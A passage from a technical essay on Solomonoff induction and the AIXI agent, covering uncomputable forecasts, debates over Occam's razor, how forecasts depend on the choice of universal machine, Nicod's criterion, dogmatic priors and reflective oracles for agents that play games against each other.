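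The same trick works for ordinary functions. Suppose a program could list every computable function that returns a value for each number, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Let g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1. Then g is computable and always returns a value, but it differs from every function on the list, so the list is incomplete. The contradiction disappears if we also allow computable functions that have no value for some inputs. Then g(i) has no value where fᵢ(i) has none, so g can be on the list. In the same way, a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a mixture over them can itself be one of them.

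At first this also seems to defeat Putnam's construction, because an opponent who approximates a probability from below can find out that it has passed one half but can never be sure that it will stay below one half.

The trouble is that a forecast is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x). A computer can approach the numerator and the denominator from below, but as both estimates rise, their ratio may move in either direction. Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that the forecasts aren't lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that goes back to Putnam's original argument. Assume, for contradiction, that a computer can approach every forecast from below, and build a sequence like this:

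1. Consider the continuations of the current string by one 1, by two 1s, by three and so on. For all of them side by side, approximate the probability M gives to yet another 1.
2. Wait until one of these approximations passes one half. This must happen, because the current string followed by endless 1s is a computable sequence, and M's forecasts converge on it.
3. Write that many 1s and then a 0.
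4. Start again from the longer string.

The approximations approach the true forecast from below, so when one of them exceeds one half, the true forecast does too. M therefore assigned a probability below one half to the 0 that follows. M can make only finitely many errors of that size on a computable sequence. The finished sequence is computable but contains infinitely many such 0s, so the assumption was false.

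The forecasts are only limit computable, which means that some program produces a series of estimates that converges to the right value. The estimates can go up as well as down, and nobody can tell how close the latest one is. Rescaling M so that no probability is lost doesn't change this. Leike and Hutter also consider removing the contribution of every program that eventually stops writing, but for some universal machines the result isn't even limit computable. Levin's wider class therefore has the benefit of keeping the forecasts limit computable.

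Anyone who wants an actual forecast has to stop that program at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) emphasises that different computable approximations need not converge to each other.

Sterkenburg tried one more way to rescue universality, which was to treat the hypotheses as rival predictors rather than possible sources of the data. The regret bound then shows that M does nearly as well as any of them, so it would succeed whenever success was possible. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended induction along similar lines. But M's forecasts are only limit computable, so if M counts as a possible predictor, every other limit-computable predictor should count too. Given an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, Putnam's construction then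 yields a limit-computable sequence that M never learns. The same problem recurs at each level if we move to still less computable predictors. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

That conclusion is right if a method must be something a person or machine could follow. M can still serve as a standard of comparison for computable predictors, because the regret bound holds whether or not anyone can calculate M.

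### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. It is easy to defend as a matter of convenience. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Hutter makes the stronger claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to predict correctly, and even says that science is the application of the razor.

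Advocates of Solomonoff induction rely on both its prior and its theorems. Solomonoff's prior favours continuations with short programs, and his 1978 theorem shows that the resulting forecasts converge. Hutter's weights of 2^(−K) give a hypothesis of Kolmogorov complexity K a regret bound of K bits, so simple patterns lead to few errors and complicated ones to more. No other prior that a short program can compute or approach from below has essentially better bounds. Hutter also argues, by counting hypotheses, that for most sources a number of errors proportional to K is unavoidable.

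Rathmanner and Hutter also credit the theory with solving an old problem about confirming general laws. If we spread our prior evenly over all possible proportions of black ravens, the law that all ravens are black has probability zero, and no number of observations can raise it. After 1,000 black ravens, this prior gives only about a 0.1% chance that the next million will all be black. The universal prior gives the law a positive weight, so evidence can confirm it.

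Sterkenburg's 2016 paper reduces the main argument to two premises and a conclusion: Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable. "Essentially every case" means every case in which the source is lower semicomputable. By the theorem of Wood and colleagues, Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the mixtures, with lower semicomputable weights, over all such sources. The conclusion is therefore that predictors which assume a lower semicomputable source are reliable if the source is lower semicomputable. As Sterkenburg puts it, "We got out what we put in". Every Bayesian mixture over a countable class is reliable in this sense for the sources in its class, whatever their weights.

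If we halve all the weights in a universal mixture and give the spare half to a single hypothesis that takes a million bits to specify, the regret bound for every other hypothesis rises by exactly one bit, and the convergence theorem still holds. The new predictor is just as reliable in the long run, despite its strong bias towards a complicated hypothesis.

Hutter could exclude this prior as unreasonable because the program that computes it is very long. But that assumes the preference for simplicity that the argument was supposed to establish. The raven example doesn't establish it either, because Hutter shows that the law that all ravens are black can be confirmed without measuring its complexity. It is enough to put half the prior on the law and spread the other half evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens. After 1,000 black ravens, the law then has a probability of 1001/1002.

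In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg restates the objection in terms of dominance. These predictors are provably reliable, but the proof uses only dominance. The prior has that property whether we describe it by program lengths or in some other way, so it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation.

The objection shows that the theorems don't justify the razor. It is still true that if the true source has a short program on the chosen machine, that program has a high weight and the number of errors is small. Justifying the razor would also require a reason to think that the sources we actually meet have short programs, which the theorems don't provide. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews the dispute and treats the philosophical question as still open.

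Sterkenburg still defends the razor in a separate argument, which is based on statistical learning theory and doesn't assume that the true or best hypothesis is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this argument, but argues that the word "simplicity" remains too vague for the razor to help much in making decisions.

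## How much depends on the machine and on other details of the definition

Program length is defined only relative to a particular universal machine. The convergence theorems hold for any such machine, so the choice matters little in the very long run, but it can greatly change the next forecast.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

Suppose that U and V are universal machines and that the shortest prefix that makes U imitate V has c bits. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on U. The bound on differences in complexity that we met earlier is called the invariance theorem. For every string x,

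K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

This holds because putting the prefix in front of the shortest program for x on V gives an input of K_V(x) + c bits that makes U produce x. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. The prefix is the same for every x, so the same constant c works for all strings. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction, with a second constant c′.

The priors obey a similar rule. Dominance, applied in both directions, gives

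2^(−c) ≤ M_U(x) / M_V(x) ≤ 2^(c′)

So the total log losses of the two priors never differ by more than the larger of the two constants, even on an endless sequence.

Sterkenburg points out that how reassuring this is depends on whether we fix the machines or the string first. For any two fixed machines, a constant number of bits becomes negligible relative to the string's length as the string grows. But if we fix the string and then choose the machines, the ratio between the two probabilities can be anything.

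Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary universal machine almost certainly gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine writes s if its first input bit is 0, and passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above one half. The theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million in one direction, because the ordinary machine needs a prefix containing all of s to imitate the second. The constant in the other direction is 1, because the second machine needs only a one-bit prefix to imitate the ordinary one.

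Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine without being arbitrary, but he guessed that reasonable choices would give complexities differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be well defined in practice (quoted in Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). Such differences matter more for a prior. Two hundred bits are few compared with the complexity of a long novel, but they change a weight by a factor of about 10^60.

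*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds the same exponential dependence for predictors trained on data from one machine's mixture and tested on data from another's. If each hypothesis's complexity differs by at most c bits between the machines, its weight, after the weights are rescaled to add up to one, differs by a factor of at most 4^c. The average-case guarantee still has the same form, and the factor doesn't grow with the length of the data, but it may be enormous.

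### Swapping two codes

A small change to the toy machine can reverse a forecast. Suppose the code 0 now writes 0101… and the code 10 writes 000…, while the codes 110 and 111 are unchanged. The probability of a first 0 is still 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. But M(01) is now 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32, so the probability of a 1 after a 0 is (17/32) / (13/16) = 17/26.

| Forecast | Original codes | Codes 0 and 10 swapped |
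|---|---|---|
| 0 as the first bit | 13/16 ≈ 81% | 13/16 ≈ 81% |
| 1 after 0 | 9/26 ≈ 35% | 17/26 ≈ 65% |
| 0 after 01 | 17/18 ≈ 94% | 33/34 ≈ 97% |
| 0 after 0101010101 | 99.98% | 99.99% |

The two machines have the same four behaviours, and no behaviour's code length differs by more than one bit between them. After a single 0, the next bit is more likely to be a 0 under one machine and a 1 under the other. After ten alternating bits, their predictions are nearly the same.

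A universal machine can have the same kind of bias. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but predicting that the next one will be grue means predicting that it will be blue. Sven Neth restates the puzzle for programs in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter.

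Such a machine is easy to build from any universal machine U. If the input starts with 0, the new machine writes ten zeros followed by endless ones, and if it starts with 1, the machine runs U on the rest of the input. Suppose U gives ten zeros a probability of 1/8. The gruesome machine gives them 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16, and 8/9 of that comes from the input starting with 0. So after ten zeros, it predicts a 1 next with probability at least 8/9.

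If an eleventh zero arrives, it eliminates the shortcut. All the remaining programs are programs for U with a 1 in front, so from then on the gruesome machine's forecasts are identical to U's. By the invariance theorem, its total log loss never exceeds U's by more than one bit. The bad forecast adds more than three bits of loss, but the shortcut had already reduced the loss by more than two bits by predicting the first ten zeros. This bound is little help to someone whose decision depends on the eleventh bit, and a badly chosen machine can do lasting damage when an agent acts on its forecasts.

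### Programs that take a detour

Some oddities of a machine don't carry over to its prior. Mark Xu's online essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes an imaginary programming language called python^10. Outside quoted text, it deletes every letter or digit that the programmer hasn't typed ten times in a row, and replaces each run of ten with a single copy, so the command "print" takes fifty characters to type. It then runs the result as ordinary Python.

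But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. A programmer can type each letter of exec ten times and put the rest of the program, in ordinary Python, between quotation marks. This adds only about 44 characters, including the brackets and quotation marks, so it is the shortest way to write nearly every program. If exec didn't exist, anyone writing a complicated enough program would save space by first writing an interpreter for a better language.

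Those 44 characters act as the constant in the invariance theorem. Two programs that both take the detour grow by the same amount, so their weights keep the same ratio as in Python. A language that is merely clumsy therefore gives much the same preferences among long programs as an efficient one. The gruesome machine is different because the shortest program for the gruesome sequence uses the shortcut and so avoids the extra length of a detour.

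Xu also uses the example to show that a machine can have desirable properties that its shortest programs lack. If the designer of python^10 had given it a security feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would not have that feature, because they would all go through exec.

### More data and background knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short string and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They reply that the forecasts become independent of the machine as the string grows. For a computable source, this follows from Solomonoff's theorem, because the forecasts of any two universal machines converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal priors, the forecasts fail to converge to each other on some sequences. None of these sequences is computable, so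 they matter mainly to someone who doubts that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter's reply also doesn't cover computable approximations.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how much data is enough. If we change the gruesome machine's shortcut so that it writes a billion zeros before the first 1, a billion observations of zero leave the shortcut's weight intact. The two machines' predictions are then close for most of that time but differ sharply at the end.

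Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest two ways to use background knowledge. A forecaster can give it to the machine as extra input and measure the complexity of each hypothesis by the shortest program that produces it with that input. This suits a partial theory that the forecaster trusts. Or the forecaster can place earlier observations before the new data and predict the continuation of the whole string. In the extreme case, the added string would contain all scientific knowledge, so no prediction problem would start from a short string.

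This works well against machines whose peculiarities have nothing to do with the problem. For example, a shortcut for ten zeros followed by ones loses all its weight if the string opens with a physics textbook. It doesn't work against a machine with a shortcut for the textbook followed by some strange continuation. We can reasonably assume that nobody has built such a machine on purpose, but that assumption is about how people choose machines and doesn't follow from the theorem.

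Choosing background knowledge is closely related to choosing a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any finite background information can be built into another universal machine, which then makes the same predictions without being given that information. The paper still recommends keeping the two separate. People would agree on a minimal machine that is an obvious choice, and each person would add an interpreter for a preferred language as background. The error bounds would then show how much each person's background contributes, though the choice of background would still be subjective.

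*Realism about the external world* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting as predictions of the theory only those that hold for every universal machine. Researchers in algorithmic information theory already apply this standard to their theorems. Under this standard, the theory no longer predicts the next bit of any particular finite string, because for each possible bit, some universal machine makes that bit very likely.

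### The search for a natural machine

Most people feel that building a million-bit string into the machine is cheating. Rathmanner and Hutter try to capture this intuition by calling a machine natural if a short program can interpret it on an agreed reference machine. The language in which "print j" produces a long random string fails this test, because any program that interprets it has to contain the whole string. They consider the basic instruction set of a real computer a fairly unbiased reference. But they admit that it would be circular to choose the reference machine because it is the most natural one, and that no consensus exists.

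A stricter definition of universality doesn't narrow the choice much either. A machine is optimal in Kolmogorov's sense if its complexities are never more than a constant above those of any other machine. The stricter definition also requires it to imitate every other machine by means of a prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that this requirement excludes none of the complexity functions in Kolmogorov's original version of the theory. On an optimal machine, no shortest program begins with a very long run of zeros, because a shorter description could replace the run. Inputs that begin this way can therefore be used to imitate other machines without changing any complexity. There are universal machines on which every string has an even complexity and others on which every complexity is odd.

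Müller tried to derive a natural weighting of machines from the mathematics itself. The machine with the built-in string s can imitate the ordinary one after a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate. Müller tests the idea with a random walk among universal machines:

1. Start at any universal machine and consider what it does after reading a 0, and after reading a 1. In each case it behaves like some machine, and at least one of the two is universal.
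2. If both are universal, toss a coin to decide which one to move to. Otherwise move to the universal one.
3. Repeat from the new machine.

If the walk settled into fixed long-run frequencies, known as a stationary distribution, it would presumably rarely visit machines that are hard to imitate. Those frequencies could then serve as weights for averaging the priors, so nobody would have to choose a machine.

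Müller proves that no such distribution exists. The proof uses an infinite series of universal machines W₁, W₂, W₃, …, where Wᵢ first reads i bits. If all of them are 0, Wᵢ then behaves like some fixed universal machine, and otherwise it behaves like the next machine in the series. A walk that reaches Wᵢ leaves the series there with probability 2^(−i), so a walk starting at W₁ stays in the series forever with probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which is about 0.29. A walk that stays in the series never returns to W₁. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

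Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution. For example, we can pick a reset word and admit only machines that switch to one particular universal machine whenever the word appears in their input. But then the weights depend on the chosen word and machine.

The failed proof attempt reflects a more general obstacle, which is that we can always rename the outputs. If we apply any computable one-to-one relabelling of strings to the outputs of every machine, the relabelled machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did. We therefore can't use any criterion based on imitation to determine which labels are the natural ones. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

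Neth's example fits this argument. If we flip every output bit after the tenth, the all-zeros sequence becomes ten zeros followed by ones, and a natural machine becomes a gruesome one. Flipping the same bits again turns the gruesome machine back into the natural one, so someone who started with gruesome labels could say that our machine has the extra complication, just as we might say of theirs. If we consider only the mathematics, Müller's argument seems right. There may still be good practical reasons to prefer one machine, such as past success with its language, but those reasons already rely on induction.

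### Averaging over every universal machine

If no machine stands out, a forecaster might include them all. Young studies this under the name hierarchical Solomonoff induction. It gives every universal machine Uᵢ a weight H(Uᵢ) and averages their priors:

P(x) = the sum over all i of H(Uᵢ) · M_i(x)

Here Mᵢ is the universal prior of Uᵢ. The weights form a hyperprior, a prior over priors. No algorithm can list all the universal machines and nothing else, but the list may include other machines, provided that no universal one is missing. Young proves that including them does not change the set of averages one can obtain.

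Such an average, as noted earlier, is always the prior of some universal machine. The converse is also true, and it is more damaging to the hope of escaping the choice. Take a gruesome universal prior G, and let A be any average that gives every universal machine some weight. Since A is lower semicomputable, it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture G. We can split off a small part δ of its weight and rescale what remains, which gives another universal mixture, G′:

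G = (1 − δ) · G′ + δ · A

So G is an average over all universal priors, with nearly all its weight on G′, which is about as gruesome as G. Averaging replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a hyperprior, and the same forecasts remain possible.

The method does, however, learn from a collection of separate sequences. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can take in such a collection only as one long string, so the order of the sequences becomes part of the data. Young treats the sequences as independent samples from one unknown source and multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine's prior gave to each sequence. If the true source has weight 2^(−200) in the hyperprior, the total excess loss is at most 200 bits, however many sequences there are. Over 1,000 sequences, that averages at most 0.2 bits per sequence.

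In effect, the data gradually select a suitable machine. This helps anyone predicting many related sequences, but the forecast for the first one still depends on weights that someone had to choose.

### Black ravens and the lost probability

Even with the machine fixed, a forecaster must decide how to handle programs that stop producing output. The forecaster can leave the universal prior as a semimeasure or, as Solomonoff preferred, normalise it by rescaling the forecasts. In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this decision affects whether an observation counts for or against a general law.

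Nicod's criterion is the principle that seeing a black raven should raise one's belief that all ravens are black. It leads to a well-known paradox because "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so by the same principle, seeing a green apple should also raise one's belief that all ravens are black.

Leike and Hutter use an alphabet of four symbols, one for each combination of black or non-black and raven or non-raven. The belief in the law is the share of the weight that belongs to programs that never write the symbol for a non-black raven. Just before an observation, the programs that fit the data so far fall into five groups, with total weights A to E:

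| What the program does next | Never writes a non-black raven | Eventually writes one |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the symbol that actually comes | C | D |
| Writes a different symbol | A | B |
| Writes nothing more | E | none |

The observation eliminates A, B and E, so the belief in the law changes from (A + C + E) / (A + B + C + D + E) to C / (C + D). It rises exactly when B·C is greater than D·(A + E). This means the belief falls if the law had proportionally more support among the eliminated programs than among the survivors.

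For example, one specially built machine has a prior that gives weight 1/2 to an endless series of non-black non-ravens, 1/4 to an endless series of black ravens, and 0.24 to one black raven followed by endless non-black ravens. The last 0.01 goes to an ordinary universal prior, which makes the whole mixture universal. The initial belief in the law that all ravens are black is at least 75%. If the first observation is a black raven, it rules out the series of non-ravens and leaves the other two series with nearly equal weight, so the belief drops to 53% or less.

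The main results don't depend on the machine. Suppose the data are a computable sequence with no non-black ravens. The belief that all ravens are black then tends to 1 with or without normalisation. Along the way, it falls at infinitely many steps without normalisation, but at only finitely many with it.

The difference comes from group E. As in the sunrise example, the programs that depart from the data at step t have little weight, so A and B are both roughly 2^(−K(t)). A program that stops writing at step t can be much shorter. Leike and Hutter construct one that starts from a simple number n and keeps writing the sequence as long as it can find a short description of the current step number. At the first step number that has none, it searches forever and writes nothing more. The program can be short because it contains a description of n but not of the step at which it stops.

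At such a step, E can be much larger than A or B. All of E counts in favour of the law, because a sequence that ends before any non-black raven appears satisfies it. The next observation eliminates E, and D shrinks so slowly that D·E exceeds B·C at infinitely many steps, so the belief falls at those steps. Normalisation sets E to zero. A and B stay comparable in size while D shrinks towards zero and C does not, so from some step onwards every observation raises the belief.

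Normalising the prior doesn't make Nicod's criterion hold in general, because on some uncomputable sequences the belief still falls infinitely often. If the data come from a random source that produces the three permitted symbols with equal probability, all the terms in the comparison shrink at the same rate. Whether a particular observation raises or lowers the belief then depends on the machine, chance, or both.

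Leike and Hutter blame the criterion. They borrow an example from the statistician I. J. Good in which there are two possible worlds. One has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and the other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking a black raven is evidence that a white raven exists.

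Good's example justifies a drop like the one from 75% to 53%. The endless drops that occur without normalisation need a separate defence, which depends on what the lost probability means. If it is the chance that the sequence ends, each new observation shows that it has continued, which leaves more opportunities for a non-black raven to appear. If it only represents ignorance about the next symbol, stopped programs shouldn't count as support for the law, and the drops are an artefact of counting them.

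## Agents that choose actions with the universal prior

A badly chosen machine adds a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss, however long the data run. An agent can lose much more, because its actions determine which data it receives. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI learns about its surroundings by Solomonoff induction and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

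### Programs that respond to actions

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Sunehag and Hutter model an environment as a Turing machine that reads actions one at a time from its input tape and writes a percept after each. A percept may depend on all the actions so far but not on later ones. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history of actions and percepts.

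The universal prior needs only one change. Programs still get their weights from coin tosses, but they now receive the agent's actions as well:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ; a₁…aₜ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p that make U write e₁…eₜ when the actions are a₁…aₜ

So ξ is the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. A forecast is again a ratio of two such probabilities. The actions themselves have no probability, because the agent chooses them. The value of a policy π is

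V(π) = Σₜ γₜ · Σ rₜ · ξ(e₁…eₜ ; a₁…aₜ)

The inner sum runs over every sequence of percepts that might arrive up to step t, with the actions π would take in response. Each term is the reward rₜ in the last percept multiplied by the probability of the whole sequence, so the sum is the expected reward at step t. The discount γₜ sets how much a reward at that step counts. The discounts have a finite sum, and dividing V by that sum gives a number between 0 and 1. AIXI is a policy with the highest possible V. If several actions tie, it may take any of them.

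Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and only two programs fit the history so far. The first program has 3/4 of the remaining weight and the second has 1/4. Button A gives a reward of 0.5 in both programs, while button B gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If only the next reward counts, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so the agent presses A.

If the next ten rewards count equally, pressing A every time is worth 5. Pressing B once reveals which program is right. The agent has a 1/4 chance of earning 10 in total by continuing to press B. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first press, then switches to A and earns 0.5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 4.5. The average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4.5 = 5.875, so the agent tries B. Trying B is worthwhile whenever more than three steps remain. AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity, because its formula already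 includes the value of using what the agent learns.

### What the agent never finds out

If the first program is changed so that pressing B stops all payments for ever, the expected total payment over ten steps is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for trying B and 5 for pressing A. Adding more steps doesn't change the choice, because both totals grow in proportion. The agent always presses A, and both programs keep outputting the same percepts, so their weights stay at 3/4 and 1/4. If the second program is the true one, the agent will always earn half of what it could have earned.

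A predictor can't get stuck in this way. It sees the next bit whatever it forecast, so a program that keeps making wrong predictions eventually loses its weight. An agent's convergence theorem covers only the history that its own actions produce. As Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, but generally not the value of the alternatives. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI never learns to act optimally in some computable environments.

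The odds of 3 to 1 in the example depend on the machine. If another machine made the second program two bits shorter, the odds would be 3 to 4, B would be worth 4/7 per step against 0.5 for A, and the agent would press B immediately. This two-bit change, which would hardly matter in sequence prediction, determines all the reward the agent will ever get.

### Dogmatic and indifferent machines

Leike and Hutter turn this weakness into a general theorem. For any computable policy π, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π for as long as π promises more than some tiny amount of reward. They call it the dogmatic prior. The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε:

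1. Define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as ξ while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives reward 0 for ever.
2. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ. It is universal, because it contains every hypothesis in ξ with a positive weight.
3. While the agent obeys π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything that happens. The share of ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε).

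With ε = 0.01, that share is about 99%. Departing from π is worth nothing if ν is right and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. If π is worth more than 0.01, the agent follows it. The gruesome machine from earlier loses its shortcut once an eleventh zero arrives, but here the only evidence against ν would come from an action the agent won't take.

The dogmatic machine is also not especially far from an ordinary one, measured by the extra program length each needs to imitate the other. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. The ordinary machine needs roughly enough extra bits to describe itself, π and ε, which is few for a policy such as "always press A". Requiring short interpreters in both directions would therefore rule out complicated dogmas more effectively than simple ones.

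The damage extends to tasks that Solomonoff induction handles well. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because once it expects π's next guess to be wrong, it expects to lose no reward by guessing differently.

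Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. If the only actions are 0 and 1, the machine that defines it first reads m random bits. It flips the agent's k-th action whenever the k-th bit is 1, then passes the result to an ordinary universal machine. The actions that reach the environment are therefore uniformly random whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

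### What remains of the optimality claims

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its value V in the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the test uses the same machine as AIXI.

AIXI can score badly if its prior and the test are based on different machines. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about a computable policy with nearly the lowest possible score, AIXI scores nearly as badly as that policy. AIXI can also score badly because of the test's prior. Suppose that prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores close to 0, while agents that start with a different action score close to 1. For any computable policy,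 including "do nothing", there is a universal prior for the test that gives the policy nearly the highest possible score.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. If another policy does better than a policy π in some environment, there is a history after which the two choose different actions. Some environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than π in that environment, so it can't be at least as good everywhere. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

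| Standard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy meets it |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | The winner depends on the machine |
| Rewards approach the best possible at every late step | No policy achieves this in all computable environments |
| Rewards approach the best possible on average over time | AIXI fails, but a policy with added exploration succeeds |

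The policy with added exploration is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the machine, but the agent has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. The standard is also questionable because it compares the agent's rewards with the best still possible from its current position, so an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where nothing it does matters any more.

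Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because no remaining optimality result is both meaningful and independent of the machine. That seems right for the class of all computable environments, because an agent that discounts the future must start collecting reward before it has explored enough to correct its prior. In a narrower class, where the agent can always undo its mistakes and cares about an ever longer future, the best Bayesian policy learns to act optimally. An agent that also considers environments with traps, where mistakes can be permanent, can't assume that it is in this narrower class.

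### An agent that is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives percepts from it, but isn't part of it. AIXI's choices aren't computable, or even lower semicomputable, so no program in its mixture computes them. The mixture therefore doesn't include the exact hypothesis that the environment contains another AIXI. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each agent's true environment is missing from its mixture, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

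Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to what the other player actually does. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in a repeated game, Bayesian players with a grain of truth end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own policy.

The condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example starts with the class of policies that cooperate until some chosen step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever the prior over this class, the best reply is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's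 last move, the best reply falls outside it. Adding that reply too would change the players' beliefs, and therefore their best replies.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. If each player simulates the other, the simulations contain each other and never finish. An imaginary device that solves the halting problem for ordinary machines doesn't help either, because the opponent may use the device too.

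### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that avoids this regress by sometimes answering at random. A machine can query the oracle about whether another machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and both machines may use the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer with any probability.

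A machine could ask an oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle said yes 60% of the time, the machine would output 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle should always have said no. The oracle is consistent only if it says yes exactly half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with probability one half, in which case the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently at once.

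An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose action 0 has an expected payoff of 0.8 and action 1 has 0.6. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. The machine may refer to a world containing other agents who use the oracle the same way, because getting the answer doesn't require running the machine or simulating those agents. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each agent plays heads half the time and tails half the time.

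Leike and colleagues apply the idea to agents like AIXI. Their class contains all computable policies and the best Bayesian policies for every lower semicomputable prior over the class, so an agent can consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. When a machine gives no output, its semimeasure loses probability. The oracle also assigns this missing probability, consistently for every machine that simulates another. At least one such oracle is limit computable, like the forecasts of Solomonoff induction.

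Even with a grain of truth in its prior, a Bayesian agent can remain dogmatic when the environment is also unknown, because it may avoid every action that would correct its prior. Leike and colleagues get convergence to near-equilibrium play by replacing Bayesian planning with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. It explores because it occasionally draws an unlikely hypothesis.

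The greatest weakness of these results is the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which extends the results, describes this assumption as critical and hard to justify. There are many reflective oracles, and for any probability measure, some of them make it computable. The choice of oracle can therefore introduce as much arbitrary information as the choice of universal machine.

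### An agent that predicts its own actions

Even with a reflective oracle, these agents treat their own policy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent predicts its own next action the same way it predicts its next percept, and it uses both to update the weights of the hypotheses.

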